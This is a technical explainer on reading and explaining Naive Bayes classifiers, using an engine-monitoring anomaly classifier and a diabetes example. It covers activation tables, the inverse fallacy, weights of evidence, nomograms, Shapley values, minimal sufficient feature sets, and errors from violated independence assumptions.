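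Confu(2,3), the indicator that is off, contributes most to that decision. With the F test alone, the posteriors would be 3 percent for no change, 34 for variance, 31 for mean and 32 for trend, so a normal signal is unlikely but the three anomalies are almost equally probable. Including the inactive Confu(2,3) multiplies the weight of variance by 0.989, mean by 0.029 and trend by 0.061, which nearly eliminates the last two. An operator who looked only at the active indicators would see just the F test and could not tell why the posterior for variance was so high.

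Two indicators can occur in only four combinations, so it is possible to write out everything this small classifier could ever answer:

| confu(2,3) | F test | No change | Variance | Mean | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 93.9% | 5.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| off | on | 6.5% | 86.3% | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| on | off | 6.2% | 0.4% | 51.1% | 42.3% |
| on | on | 0.04% | 0.6% | 49.3% | 50.0% |

When both indicators are on, the classifier outputs a trend, but the posterior of a trend is less than one percentage point above that of a jump. The two indicators can therefore make it clear that the level has moved without showing which kind of change occurred. Adding the indicator in the last row of the first table settles many of these cases. If it is also on, the posterior of a trend rises to 99.6 percent. If it is off, a jump becomes more probable, at 74 percent against 25 percent for a trend.

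The 23 indicators have more than eight million possible combinations (2²³), too many to list the answer for each. The arithmetic for any one signal is the same, but with 23 factors per class instead of two.

### What an auditor can find without a case

Someone who has to approve the classifier can check the table for weaknesses before the first alarm comes in. If two columns are nearly equal, the classifier will confuse those two classes. The entries for mean and trend, for example, differ by less than 0.05 in 19 of the 23 rows. From these two columns alone, an auditor could guess that none of the tests is designed for trends.

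Of the remaining four rows, three use the F test and separate the two classes only moderately. The best of them is conff(3,5), which is on for 54 percent of jumps and 12 percent of trends. Only the last row separates the classes sharply, with probabilities of 0.003 for jumps and 0.673 for trends. If this indicator is on, the signal is almost certainly a trend. But it is off for about a third of trends, so finding it off favors a jump by only about 3 to 1 (0.997 to 0.327).

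An auditor would therefore expect more trends to be mislabeled as jumps than the reverse. The paper counts these errors only for the classifier with all 810 indicators, which fits this pattern. It labeled 195 of 829 trends as jumps, but only 37 of 829 jumps as trends. How serious such a mix-up would be depends on the repair, though the operator would at least know that the level had moved.

Another weakness is that, although the table has 23 indicators, detecting a variance shift depends mostly on seven of them, all versions of the F test. The 14 U test rows have nearly the same entries in the variance column as under no change, so they cannot distinguish a variance shift from a healthy signal. The two Kolmogorov-Smirnov rows help a little, with probabilities of 0.294 and 0.088 under a variance shift, against 0.016 for both under no change. The F test assumes Gaussian noise. If a real engine's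 noise is not Gaussian, all seven F test indicators may go wrong together, and the U test rows can't make up for them.

The largest entry in each column is the share of that class that the best single indicator detects. It is 0.992 for jumps, 0.963 for trends and 0.853 for variance shifts. The best indicator therefore misses about 15 percent of variance shifts. Many of these are presumably very slight, because the simulation draws the new standard deviation evenly from 1.01 to 5, and a rise from 1 to 1.1 would be hard for any test to find. The table can't show whether another F test catches the signals that the best one misses, because each entry describes one indicator by itself. To find out, the auditor needs to know how often the indicators are on together.

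The table does not cover faults that have no column. For instance, a signal that begins to oscillate belongs to none of the four classes, but the classifier will still assign it to one of them. The table does not include an estimate of how often that would happen.

### Which signals the table describes

Rabenoro and colleagues do not say how they computed the table, but they seem to have used the whole data set, including the signals on which they tested the classifier. Every entry in the "no change" column is a multiple of 1/3000 (0.00033333, 0.0013333 and 0.010333, for example, are 1/3000, 4/3000 and 31/3000), and every entry in the other three columns is a multiple of 1/1000. These denominators match set A, which has exactly 3,000 normal signals and 1,000 of each anomaly. The classifier learned from only about 1,000 signals, some 500 of them normal, and with 500 signals the smallest possible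 entry above zero would be 0.002. The paper also mentions at least 250 learning signals per class, but multiples of 1/250 do not fit either.

The table describes the four classes more accurately because it uses more signals than the learning set, but its numbers are probably not quite the ones the classifier multiplies. The difference should be a few hundredths at most for an entry such as 0.83, but it could be proportionally much larger for the 0.003 in the last row, which stands for three jumps in a thousand. Perhaps one or none of the 170 or so jumps in the learning set activated that indicator. If one did, the entry would be 0.006 and the likelihood ratio in favor of a trend would be about 112 to 1, half the 224 to 1 from the printed table. If none did, the entry would be zero unless the program corrects for zero counts.

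An operator who recalculates a decision from the printed table could therefore get a somewhat different posterior from the software's. If the table is meant to let people check the classifier, it is safest to print the classifier's own numbers, with the wider estimates beside them if there is room.

### The probability of an alarm and the probability of a fault

The 0.83 in the F test's row under "variance" is the proportion of variance shifts for which the indicator comes on. An operator may misread it as the probability that a signal is a variance shift when the indicator is on, which is 34 percent for the mix of signals in set A. The indicator is on for 830 variance shifts, 742 jumps, 779 trends and 62 normal signals, so variance shifts account for 830 of 2,413 activations.

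Psychologists call this mistake the inverse fallacy. Villejoubert and Mandel (2002), in *The inverse fallacy*, asked 45 people to judge the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence. The inverse probability, that of the evidence given the hypothesis, predicted how far their answers strayed from Bayes's theorem. People trained in a field that uses such figures can make the mistake too. Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues (2023), in *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, cite an earlier experiment in which clinicians estimated the probability of a disease from a positive test. Only 10 percent got it right when they received the information as conditional probabilities, and many instead gave the test's sensitivity, which is its activation probability in the class of sick people.

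The F test entries in the engine table are 0.83, 0.742 and 0.779 for the three anomalies. An operator who misreads these as the probabilities of each anomaly given the signal should notice the mistake when reading the whole row, because a signal can't be 83 percent likely to be one anomaly and 78 percent likely to be another. The mistake is harder to notice in a row such as 0.0017, 0.69, 0.518 and 0.221, also from the table, though these entries add up to more than 1 too.

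It would be possible to print the other direction instead. The tables that Garcia and colleagues give for their medical data do this, with the probability of diabetes above and below each cut-off. In a worked example, the same paper also counts how many people with and without diabetes fall on each side, so it is possible to compare the two directions for the same indicator:

| Indicator | On, with diabetes | On, without diabetes | Probability of "on" given diabetes | Probability of diabetes given "on" |
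|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose above 127 | 173 | 109 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Body mass index above 29.8 | 220 | 256 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| More than 6 pregnancies | 94 | 74 | 0.35 | 0.56 |

Both probabilities have the same numerator, the number of people who have diabetes and for whom the indicator is on. The denominator of the first is the 267 people with diabetes, and the denominator of the second is everyone for whom the indicator is on. The glucose indicator is on for 282 people, so the two denominators are similar and mistaking the first probability for the second would do no harm. The body mass index indicator is on for 476 people, and the same mistake nearly doubles the apparent risk. The pregnancies indicator is on for only 168 people, so the mistake would lead someone to underestimate the risk.

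There is good evidence that the second direction is easier to understand. In *Bayesian versus diagnostic information in physician-patient communication*, Brose, Binder and colleagues (2023) showed 109 people videos of a doctor explaining a test result. In one version, the doctor said that 50 of 1,000 patients have thyroid cancer, that 20 of these 50 have a conspicuous scan, and that 110 of the other 950 do too. In the other, the doctor said that 130 of 1,000 patients have a conspicuous scan and that 20 of these 130 have cancer. Participants were then asked how many patients with a conspicuous scan have cancer. 10 percent answered correctly after hearing the first kind of figures, and 72 percent did after hearing the second.

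The comparison is a little unfair because the second version contains the answer, while the first requires addition. But an activation table gives the operator figures like those in the first version, and the sum is harder with four classes than with two. Each participant did both versions, with and without a diagram that showed the figures in both directions. The diagram raised the share of correct answers to 37 percent for the first version and lowered it to 61 percent for the second. The participants were mostly young and well educated, and none had the months of practice that an engine operator would get with the same table.

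Activation probabilities are still worth printing because they don't depend on the mix of classes. The probability of a variance shift given an active F test is 34 percent only because half the signals in set A are normal, and it would have to be recalculated for any other mix. The activation probability of 0.83 stays the same as long as variance shifts themselves look the same. Activation probabilities are also the numbers that Naive Bayes multiplies. A reader can't multiply the 0.61 for glucose by the 0.46 for body mass index to combine them, because each already includes the prior, and the product would count it twice.

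Printing counts would serve both purposes. The row for the F test could show 62 of 3,000, 830 of 1,000, 742 of 1,000 and 779 of 1,000, followed by the total, 2,413. The reader could then get either probability with one division. The total matters most because Brose and colleagues used counts in both versions of their videos, and most people who had to add the counts themselves still failed.

### A diagnosis by calculator

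The worked example in Garcia and colleagues follows one patient from the measurements to the posterior. The other 767 people serve as training data, 267 with diabetes and 500 without, so the priors are 0.348 and 0.652. (The full data set has 268 people with diabetes, which means that this patient was one of them.) The last two columns give the factor for each class:

| Measurement | Cut-off | Patient | Indicator | Diabetes | No diabetes |
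|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancies | 6 | 9 | on | 0.353 | 0.149 |
| Glucose | 127 | 171 | on | 0.647 | 0.219 |
| Blood pressure | 68 | 110 | on | 0.677 | 0.536 |
| Skin thickness | 31 | 24 | off | 0.617 | 0.765 |
| Insulin | 120 | 240 | on | 0.379 | 0.201 |
| Body mass index | 29.8 | 45.4 | on | 0.822 | 0.512 |
| Family history score | 0.527 | 0.721 | on | 0.446 | 0.279 |
| Age | 28 | 54 | on | 0.732 | 0.408 |

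The eight factors multiply to 0.00970 for diabetes and 0.000157 for no diabetes. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.00338 and 0.000102, and dividing the first by their sum gives a posterior of 0.97 for diabetes.

No single measurement is close to decisive. Glucose, the strongest, favors diabetes by about 3 to 1, and blood pressure by only 1.3 to 1. If the eight indicators are independent within each class, together they favor diabetes by 62 to 1. Skin thickness is the only one that counts against diabetes, and without it the posterior probability of diabetes would be 0.976 instead of 0.971.

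The table shows the factors for one particular patient, so it is not quite an activation table. For skin thickness, 0.617 is the probability that the indicator is off. An activation table would have 0.383 in that cell, and a clinician using the printed column for a patient with thicker skin folds would first have to subtract 0.617 from 1. The caption describes each probability as the count divided by the class size, but the printed values match the count plus one divided by the class size plus two. For pregnancies, this changes the value from 94/267 = 0.352 to 95/269 = 0.353, which is too small a difference to affect the diagnosis.

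The insulin row has a more serious problem. By the counts in the example, 166 people with diabetes and 400 without it have insulin at or below the cut-off, so the probability of diabetes in that group should be 166/566, or 29 percent. The paper's summary table gives 15 percent. The most likely explanation is missing data. The data set records a missing insulin value as zero, and the worked example seems to count those people as below the cut-off, while the summary leaves them out. This could also explain why the skin thickness cut-off is 31 in the example and 23 in the summary. If missing values were counted this way, 0.379 is the share of all people with diabetes who had their insulin measured and were above 120, and the share among people with diabetes who were measured must be higher.

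## Explaining a single decision

The activation table describes the classes in general. An explanation of why one signal got its label also has to show how much each of that signal's indicators moved the result. This is unusually easy to calculate in Naive Bayes because the formula has a separate factor for each indicator. Choosing what to show is harder, since several correct explanations of the same decision can highlight different indicators.

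### From a product to a sum

Dividing the posterior of class $k$ by the posterior of class $l$ cancels the denominator of the Naive Bayes formula:

$$\frac{P(k\mid x)}{P(l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_l}\prod_{j}\frac{P(x_j\mid k)}{P(x_j\mid l)}$$

Each ratio in the product is the likelihood ratio of one indicator. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{P(k\mid x)}{P(l\mid x)}=\ln\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_l}+\sum_{j}w_j$$

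The left side is the posterior log-odds of $k$ against $l$, and the first term on the right is the prior log-odds. The remaining terms are the weights of evidence:

$$w_j=\begin{cases}\ln\dfrac{p_{jk}}{p_{jl}} & \text{if indicator } j \text{ is on}\\[8pt] \ln\dfrac{1-p_{jk}}{1-p_{jl}} & \text{if it is off}\end{cases}$$

A positive weight favors $k$ and a negative one favors $l$. A weight of 0.69 doubles the odds, and a weight of 2.3 multiplies them by ten.

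The two-indicator decision from the previous section, where confu(2,3) was off and the F test was on, looks like this for a variance shift against no change:

| Term | Calculation | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | ln(1/6 ÷ 1/2) | −1.10 |
| confu(2,3) off | ln(0.989 ÷ 0.9897) | 0.00 |
| F test on | ln(0.830 ÷ 0.0207) | +3.69 |
| Total | | +2.59 |

A total of 2.59 means odds of about 13 to 1, which matches the earlier posteriors of 86.3 and 6.5 percent. The prior counts against a variance shift, but the F test outweighs it.

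The statistician I. J. Good, who popularized the weight of evidence, gave a reason for using the logarithm. In *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, Alvarez-Melis, Vaughan and colleagues (2019) summarize it as three requirements. The measure should depend only on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. Together with the prior, it should determine the posterior. The measures for two pieces of evidence should also add up, provided that the second is calculated given the first. Only the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, up to a constant factor, meets all three. Naive Bayes assumes that the indicators are conditionally independent given the class, so each indicator's measure can be calculated without reference to the others.

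Alvarez-Melis and colleagues want explanations to list the prior separately, as the table above does, because people reason badly about posteriors that mix base rates with evidence. They demonstrate the method on a Naive Bayes classifier for breast tumors. It labels one tumor malignant because the cells' concavity and compactness count very strongly for malignancy, even though the prior and the cells' radius and area all count slightly against it. A doctor who saw only the label, or only the strongest evidence, would not know that some measurements favored a benign diagnosis.

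### Evidence against what?

The weight of zero for confu(2,3) seems to contradict the previous section, where this indicator contributed most to the decision. Both statements are correct, but they involve different comparisons. These are the weights for a variance shift against each of the other three classes:

| Term | Against no change | Against a jump | Against a trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | −1.10 | 0 | 0 |
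| confu(2,3) off | 0.00 | +3.53 | +2.79 |
| F test on | +3.69 | +0.11 | +0.06 |
| Total | +2.59 | +3.64 | +2.85 |

The F test distinguishes the signal from a normal one but is almost useless for telling the anomalies apart. Confu(2,3) does the reverse, so neither alone explains the label.

A weight can even change sign depending on the alternative. Ratef(0.1), another row of the engine table, is on if the F test is positive in at least 10 percent of the windows. When it is on, its weight for a jump is +5.74 against no change, +0.85 against a trend, and −0.29 against a variance shift. A description of evidence for a jump is therefore incomplete unless it names the alternative. An operator deciding whether to confirm or reject an alarm will mostly want the comparison with no change. Comparisons among the anomalies are more useful for finding the cause of a confirmed anomaly.

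With four classes, a full explanation needs only three comparisons, but a classifier for fifty faults would need 49. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues propose ruling out classes in groups, as a doctor might first rule out bacterial diseases and then choose among the viral ones. In the engine example, the first step could compare jumps and trends, in which the level of the signal moves, with the other two classes, in which it doesn't. The prior adds 0.69 in favor of an unmoved level, and confu(2,3) adds 3.09 because it is off. The F test subtracts 1.24 because it is on more often for jumps and trends than for the other two classes taken together. The total of 2.55 means odds of about 13 to 1 that the level has not moved. The second step compares a variance shift with no change, and the F test determines the result.

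Their program chooses the groups itself by looking for the split with the largest total weight of evidence, favoring groups of equal size. Among the two-against-two splits here, this rule would select the one that sets variance shifts and trends against jumps and normal signals, which has a weight of 3.04. The split by level has a weight of 1.85. The arithmetic is right, but an engineer would probably find the pairing baffling. Groups that engineers define in advance, by subsystem or type of repair, would be easier to follow.

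### Rankings, bars and nomograms

For the engine classifier, Rabenoro and colleagues suggest calculating each indicator's likelihood ratio between two classes and showing the operator the indicators that discriminate most in that case. For a variance shift against no change, the F test would come first, at 40 to 1. Taking logarithms also helps with the sorting. A ratio of 1/34 is as strong as a ratio of 34, but it would be at the bottom of a list sorted by ratio. Their logarithmic weights are −3.53 and +3.53, so sorting by absolute value puts them together.

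A ranking shows only the order of the indicators. A bar chart also shows the balance between them if evidence for the class extends to the right, evidence against it extends to the left, and the prior has its own bar. Szafron, Greiner and colleagues (*Explaining Naïve Bayes Classifications*) built a graphical display for Naive Bayes because training data often contain errors, so users have reason not to accept a label blindly.

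A nomogram is a chart that replaces a calculation. In *Nomograms for Visualization of Naive Bayesian Classifier*, Možina, Demšar and colleagues (2004) adapted nomograms that cancer doctors use with a related method, logistic regression. Their example predicts who survived the *Titanic*. Of the 2,201 people on board, 711 survived, so the overall odds of survival were 711/1,490, or 0.48. Among the women, 344 survived and 126 died, so their odds were 2.73. Dividing the women's odds by the overall odds gives 5.7, whose logarithm is 1.74. By Bayes's theorem, this equals the weight of evidence from the formula above.

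Each feature has a horizontal scale with its values marked at their weights. The chart converts the largest weight, 1.74 for women, to 100 points to make the sums easier. Being a child adds a little under 50 points, which raises the probability of survival from 32 to 52 percent. Traveling in first class adds about 70, and a scale at the bottom of the chart converts the total of 120 into a probability of about 80 percent. A feature that the reader doesn't know adds nothing. The chart also describes the classifier in general, because a feature with a long scale can make a large difference.

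The chart can also show the uncertainty of each weight. For the F test's weight of 3.69, the formula in Možina and colleagues gives a 95 percent interval of 3.4 to 3.9 if the estimate uses all of set A. With the roughly one thousand signals the engine classifier learned from, the interval would be about 3.1 to 4.3. Most of this uncertainty arises because only about ten normal signals in the learning set turn the F test on.

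Nomograms are still in use. The data-mining program Orange offers them for Naive Bayes and logistic regression, and its *Nomogram* page lists ten as the default number of features. Byeon (2022), in *Developing a Predictive Model for Depressive Disorders Using Stacking Ensemble*, made one to help family doctors recognize older women at risk of depression. Byeon chose its six variables with an ensemble of other models and presents the nomogram as a solution to the ensemble being a black box. But the nomogram explains only the Naive Bayes classifier built on those variables, not how the ensemble reaches its own predictions.

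Možina and colleagues acknowledge that a nomogram shows one class at a time. With more than two classes, their formula can also misstate the classifier's posterior, because it treats all the alternatives as a single class. For the engine signal, a variance shift against everything else would have a prior of −1.61 and weights of +0.48 for confu(2,3) and +0.96 for the F test. These add up to −0.17, a probability of 46 percent, whereas the classifier's actual posterior is 86 percent.

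The error comes from adding the weights, which treats the two indicators as independent within each class. They can't be independent in a class that mixes normal signals, jumps and trends, because jumps and trends usually turn both on and normal signals usually turn on neither. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (Lemaire and Clérot, 2026) also compares each class with all the rest, and states in a footnote that this requires an additional independence assumption.

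Calculating each weight given the indicators already counted produces the right total, but the weights then depend on the order of counting. The F test has a weight of 0.96 if it comes first and 2.97 if it comes after confu(2,3), although the total is 1.84 either way. An operator would have no reason to prefer either order.

An older measure, which Možina and colleagues attribute to Kononenko, avoids this by giving each indicator a separate score for every class. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the class's probability after seeing the indicator, minus the same logarithm before. When the F test is on, each of the three anomalies gains about one bit, roughly doubling its probability, and the no-change class loses 4.3 bits. The difference between any two scores is the weight of evidence for that pair of classes. Možina and colleagues object that the reader has to add up the scores for each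 class and rescale the results to sum to one. This is a serious drawback for a printed chart but hardly matters on a screen, where software can do the arithmetic.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Each player receives the average amount they add to the payoff across every order in which the players could join. In machine learning, the players are features and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. The calculation is slow for most models because a feature's contribution depends on which features were added before it.

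For Naive Bayes with two classes, it takes one subtraction. Before anyone looks at indicator $j$, the best guess for its weight is its average over some reference population. Looking at it replaces the average with the actual weight, and the size of this change is the same whatever else is known. The average over all orders is therefore

$$\phi_j=w_j-\overline{w}_j,$$

where $\overline{w}_j$ is the average weight of the indicator in the reference population. Lemaire and Clérot give this formula for a version of Naive Bayes that also multiplies each feature's weight by a learned importance. In the ordinary version, every importance is 1.

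*An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé, 2023) compared exact Shapley values with plain weights of evidence and with KernelShap, a general-purpose approximation, on ten data sets. All three agreed fairly well, but the exact calculation was far faster than KernelShap because its running time grows only in proportion to the number of features.

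The formula becomes more revealing for yes/no indicators. Let $q$ be the share of the reference population for which the indicator is on, and let $w_{\text{on}}$ and $w_{\text{off}}$ be its two possible weights. Then

$$\phi_{\text{on}}=(1-q)\,(w_{\text{on}}-w_{\text{off}}),\qquad \phi_{\text{off}}=-q\,(w_{\text{on}}-w_{\text{off}}).$$

An indicator in its usual state gets a small Shapley value, however strong its evidence. For example, the weight of confu(2,3) being off is −3.53 for a jump against no change. With three normal signals for every jump, as in set A, the indicator's Shapley value is −2.02. In a fleet with one jump per thousand signals, it would be about −0.09, because almost every engine has this indicator off. The weight would still be −3.53, since it does not depend on the mix of classes.

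Inactive indicators would thus nearly disappear from a Shapley display for a healthy fleet, even though they still count as much against a jump as before. This is reasonable if the operator wants to know how this engine differs from a typical one, but misleading if they want to know why the classifier rejected a jump. A display of Shapley values should at least state the reference population.

Comparisons between two cases are unaffected, because the same average is subtracted from both. Lemaire and Clérot measure how similar two cases are by comparing their evidence feature by feature. They tested the measure on twelve data sets by giving each case the label of its nearest neighbor. The labels were correct 83.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 82.6 and 82.3 percent for two older measures, but the differences were not statistically significant. In engine monitoring, an operator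 could use this measure to find earlier signals similar to the current one and look up what the inspections had found.

For more than two classes, the 2023 method sums a feature's absolute Shapley values over all classes. Lemaire and Clérot advise against this when comparing cases, because the sum doesn't show which class the feature favored. An operator given only the sum would lack this information too.

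### Indicators that settle the label

Another way to explain a decision is to find a few indicators that were enough to produce it. In *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) look for minimal sets of indicators that guarantee the label. If the indicators in such a set keep their values, the label stays the same whatever values the others take. Removing any indicator from the set would break this guarantee.

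For two classes, the search is short. Each indicator has an observed weight and a worst-case weight, which is the lower of its two possible weights. The gap between them is how much the label's log-odds would fall if the indicator changed to its less favorable state. The program starts with every indicator at its worst-case weight, then restores the observed weights one at a time, largest gap first, until the log-odds are above zero. The restored indicators form the smallest possible set.

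The paper's example classifier predicts whether a listener is young or old from which of four radio stations they like. Only 10 percent of listeners are young. One listener likes the first and third stations but not the second and fourth, and the classifier puts the probability that this person is young at about 93 percent. The first two answers guarantee that label whatever the other two are. Liking the third station is evidence against youth, so that answer already has the value least favorable to the label, and its gap is zero. It can therefore never be part of a minimal set, and an operator who saw only the set would not learn of the contrary evidence.

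Fixing the first two answers guarantees the label "young", but the probability of "young" still falls to about 51 percent when the other two answers count against it as much as possible.

Two rows of the engine table show how a minimal set can disagree with a ranking by weight. Lseqf(0.3) is on if the F test is positive in an unbroken run of at least 30 percent of the windows. The table has two rows with this label, and the example uses the one that is on for 59 percent of jumps. Lsequ(0.1) is defined the same way for the U test, with a threshold of 10 percent. Suppose the classifier has only these two indicators, both are on, and it must choose between a jump and no change. The prior log-odds are −1.10, as before.

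| Indicator | On, no change | On, jump | Weight if on | Weight if off | Gap | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lseqf(0.3) | 0.009 | 0.590 | +4.15 | −0.88 | 5.03 | 4.25 |
| lsequ(0.1) | 0.063 | 0.992 | +2.76 | −4.76 | 7.53 | 5.31 |

The total is 5.81, so the probability of a jump is 99.7 percent. The F test indicator adds the most to the total, but the label depends on the U test indicator. If the U test indicator had been off, the total would have been −1.10 + 4.15 − 4.76 = −1.71, and the label would have been "no change". If the F test indicator had been off instead, the total would have been −1.10 + 2.76 − 0.88 = 0.78, and the label would still have been a jump, with a probability of 69 percent. The minimal set therefore consists of the U test indicator alone.

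The F test indicator is hardly ever on for normal signals, so finding it on is strong evidence of a jump. Finding it off would mean little, because it is off for 41 percent of jumps. The U test indicator is on for nearly every jump, so finding it off would almost rule one out. The U test also ranks first by Shapley value (calculated here for the normal signals and jumps of set A), because Shapley values depend on the gap too.

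An operator can use the weight to find the most unusual sign of a jump, and the minimal set to see what to check before overruling the classifier. If the F test result came from a faulty reading, the classifier would still assign the same label without it, but with much less confidence.

Unlike the weights, the minimal set depends on the prior. If there were more than about 6.5 normal signals for every jump, the U test indicator would no longer be enough by itself, so the set would contain both indicators.

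A case can have a great many minimal sets. Marques-Silva and colleagues counted them for 94,174 cases from 37 data sets, stopping at one million per case, and found an average of more than 29,000 per case. Listing a million sets never took more than 12 seconds. A display that shows only one set can leave out thousands of equally valid ones. Showing the smallest set is a sensible default, as is counting how often each feature appears across all the sets.

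Even the smallest set may be too long to read. In *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2022) shorten the sets by requiring only that the label stay the same with high probability, such as 95 percent. They calculate this probability as if the remaining features took all their values equally often, which is far from true of engine indicators. In the example above, fixing only the F test indicator would preserve the label with 50 percent probability under their method, because the U test indicator would be on half the time. By the classifier's own probabilities, the U test indicator is on in about 95 percent of the cases where the F test indicator is on. The label would then stay the same with about 95 percent probability, making the F test indicator alone a fairly good explanation.

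With more than two classes, the chosen class must score higher than every other class, so a single list of gaps is no longer enough. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) addresses this by translating the classifier into one logical formula per class, which is true for exactly the cases the classifier assigns to that class. The method covers Bayesian networks, which include Naive Bayes classifiers.

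In one example, a patient has high blood pressure, a positive scan and a normal heart rate, and the classifier diagnoses type 2 of a disease with three types. If the blood pressure were normal, the diagnosis would change to type 1. Getting to type 0 takes at least two changes, such as normal blood pressure and a negative scan. So the questions "Why type 2?" and "Why not type 0?" have different answers.

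The same is true of the variance shift at the start of this section. Both indicators have to keep their values to guarantee that label over all three rival labels. The F test being on is enough to guarantee it over no change, and confu(2,3) being off is enough to guarantee it over a jump or a trend.

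## When indicators depend on each other

Weights of evidence, nomograms and minimal sets all take each indicator's contribution from its own row of the activation table. This is correct only if the indicators are independent within each class. The table can't show whether they are, because it doesn't record how the indicators vary together. It contains 92 numbers for the 23 indicators of set A, whereas describing how 23 yes/no indicators behave together would take more than eight million probabilities for each class.

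The table doesn't show how often even two indicators are on together. The two F test indicators that detect the most variance shifts are on for 85.3 and 84.1 percent of them. Going by the table alone, both could be on for anywhere from 69.4 to 84.1 percent of variance shifts, and both could be off for anywhere from zero to 14.7 percent.

Naive Bayes assumes that indicators are independent. When they aren't, it can count the same evidence several times or miss evidence that appears only in a combination of indicators.

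### Four indicators, one test

These are the first four of the 14 U test indicators in the ranking, sorted here by how rarely they come on for normal signals:

| Indicator | On, no change | On, jump | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| confu(3,5) | 0.0013 | 0.923 | 692 |
| confu(2,3) | 0.0103 | 0.971 | 94 |
| U test | 0.0273 | 0.977 | 36 |
| confu(4,5) | 0.0343 | 0.986 | 29 |

If all four indicators are on, Naive Bayes multiplies their ratios and gets about 67 million to 1 in favor of a jump. This implies a normal signal turns on all four only once in 77 million. But set A has 3,000 normal signals, and four of those signals turned on confu(3,5). If even one of the four also turned on the other three indicators, the true ratio in set A is below 3,000 to 1.

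The ratio may well be exactly 692 to 1. The entries never decrease down the list in any column, including the two columns left out here, as we would expect if each indicator forces the next one on. In that case, all four are on whenever confu(3,5) is, and the other three add no information. Rabenoro and colleagues omit the settings that would confirm this.

With more rows, the product becomes implausibly large. If every U test indicator except the last is on, it is about 3 × 10²⁴ to 1, even though the signal has at most 200 readings.

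*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which describes a model for weighing evidence about consciousness in AI systems, compares the mistake to buying a newspaper twice and treating the second copy as confirmation. It adds that two newspapers relying on the same wire report provide a little more evidence than two copies of one newspaper, but less than two independent reports. U tests with different window lengths are like the two newspapers, because they examine the same readings in slightly different ways.

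Double counting does not change the label when all the evidence agrees, but it can when a repeated indicator opposes several others. Langley and Sage (2013, originally 1994) note in *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* that an exact copy squares the indicator's factor, and they give a small example. A case belongs to class A if at least two of three indicators are on, and otherwise to class B. If all eight combinations are equally common, each indicator is on for three quarters of class A and one quarter of class B. Each indicator therefore multiplies the odds of class A by 3 when it is on and divides them by 3 when it is off, so the classifier follows the majority and labels every case correctly.

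Adding a copy of the first indicator can produce ties. If the first is on and the other two are off, the odds are 3 × 3 for A and 3 × 3 against. They also tie if the first is off and the other two are on. The correct label is B in the first case and A in the second, so a classifier that always breaks ties the same way gets one of them wrong, however many examples it learns from. With a second copy, it would get both wrong.

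Something similar probably explains why the engine classifier with all 810 indicators mistook so many normal signals for variance shifts. A chance fluctuation that passes one F test will also pass many near-copies of that test, and each one multiplies the odds of a variance shift again.

### One indicator that forces another on

Some indicators are nested, so whenever one is on, another is too. For example, a test result that is significant at the strict level is also significant at the lenient level. The confirmation rules are also nested. If three out of five windows are positive, two of them are always at most two places apart, so they fit within three consecutive windows. With the same test settings, whenever confu(3,5) is on, confu(2,3) is therefore on too, and so is the simple U test.

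Suppose a strict indicator is on for 1 percent of normal signals and 80 percent of jumps, and its lenient version for 15 and 92 percent. (The numbers are invented.) Only three states are possible:

| State | Normal signals | Jumps | True ratio for a jump | Naive Bayes ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 1% | 80% | 80 | 491 |
| Only the lenient one on | 14% | 12% | 0.86 | 1.24 |
| Both off | 85% | 8% | 0.09 | 0.02 |

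In the first and last rows, Naive Bayes exaggerates evidence that points in the right direction. In the middle row, it gets the direction wrong. That state is slightly more common among normal signals, but Naive Bayes counts it as evidence for a jump and mislabels it if the two classes are equally common. This happens because it uses the lenient indicator's full ratio of about 6 to 1, although most of that ratio comes from large jumps, which would also have turned on the strict indicator.

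If one indicator is a stricter version of another, its entry can't be higher than the other's in any column. An auditor can look for pairs of rows that fit this pattern, but many unrelated pairs will fit it too, so the check only finds candidates. With the tests' settings, the auditor could tell for certain which pairs are nested.

### Evidence that only a pair contains

Missed combinations are harder to find because the table contains no sign of them. Suppose that in a healthy engine, fuel flow and exhaust temperature are always either both above average or both below average, while in a faulty engine, exactly one of them is above average.

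| | Healthy | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel flow above average | 50% | 50% |
| Temperature above average | 50% | 50% |
| Both above average | 50% | 0% |
| Exactly one above average | 0% | 100% |
| Neither above average | 50% | 0% |

The activation table would contain only the first two rows. Every likelihood ratio in them is 1, so the posterior equals the prior whatever the indicators show. More examples don't change this, even though a person could classify every case correctly by comparing the two indicators. This is an extreme version of the mismatches between subsystems that operators already have to look for.

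*On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss* (Domingos and Pazzani, 1997) tested this kind of rule, known as exclusive OR, with two relevant indicators and six irrelevant ones. Naive Bayes got 46.1 percent of the test cases right, slightly worse than guessing. The test cases were all the combinations not used for training, so any chance pattern in the training half was probably reversed in the test half. When the program replaced the two relevant indicators with a single feature that recorded both values, accuracy rose to 100 percent.

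The same method failed on a parity rule, where the class depends on whether the number of certain indicators that are on is odd or even. Joining one pair raised accuracy only from 42.4 to 43.5 percent. In a parity rule, no pair is informative without the other indicators, so a search that tries one pair at a time can't identify which pairs to join.

### The missing term

Double counting and missed combinations come from the same omission. For two indicators, the correct log ratio between classes $k$ and $l$ is

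$$\ln\frac{P(x_1,x_2\mid k)}{P(x_1,x_2\mid l)}=w_1+w_2+\ln\frac{r_k}{r_l},\qquad r_k=\frac{P(x_1,x_2\mid k)}{P(x_1\mid k)\,P(x_2\mid k)}.$$

The number $r_k$ is the frequency of the pair of values in class $k$ divided by the frequency it would have if the indicators were independent in that class. Naive Bayes adds the two weights and leaves out the last term.

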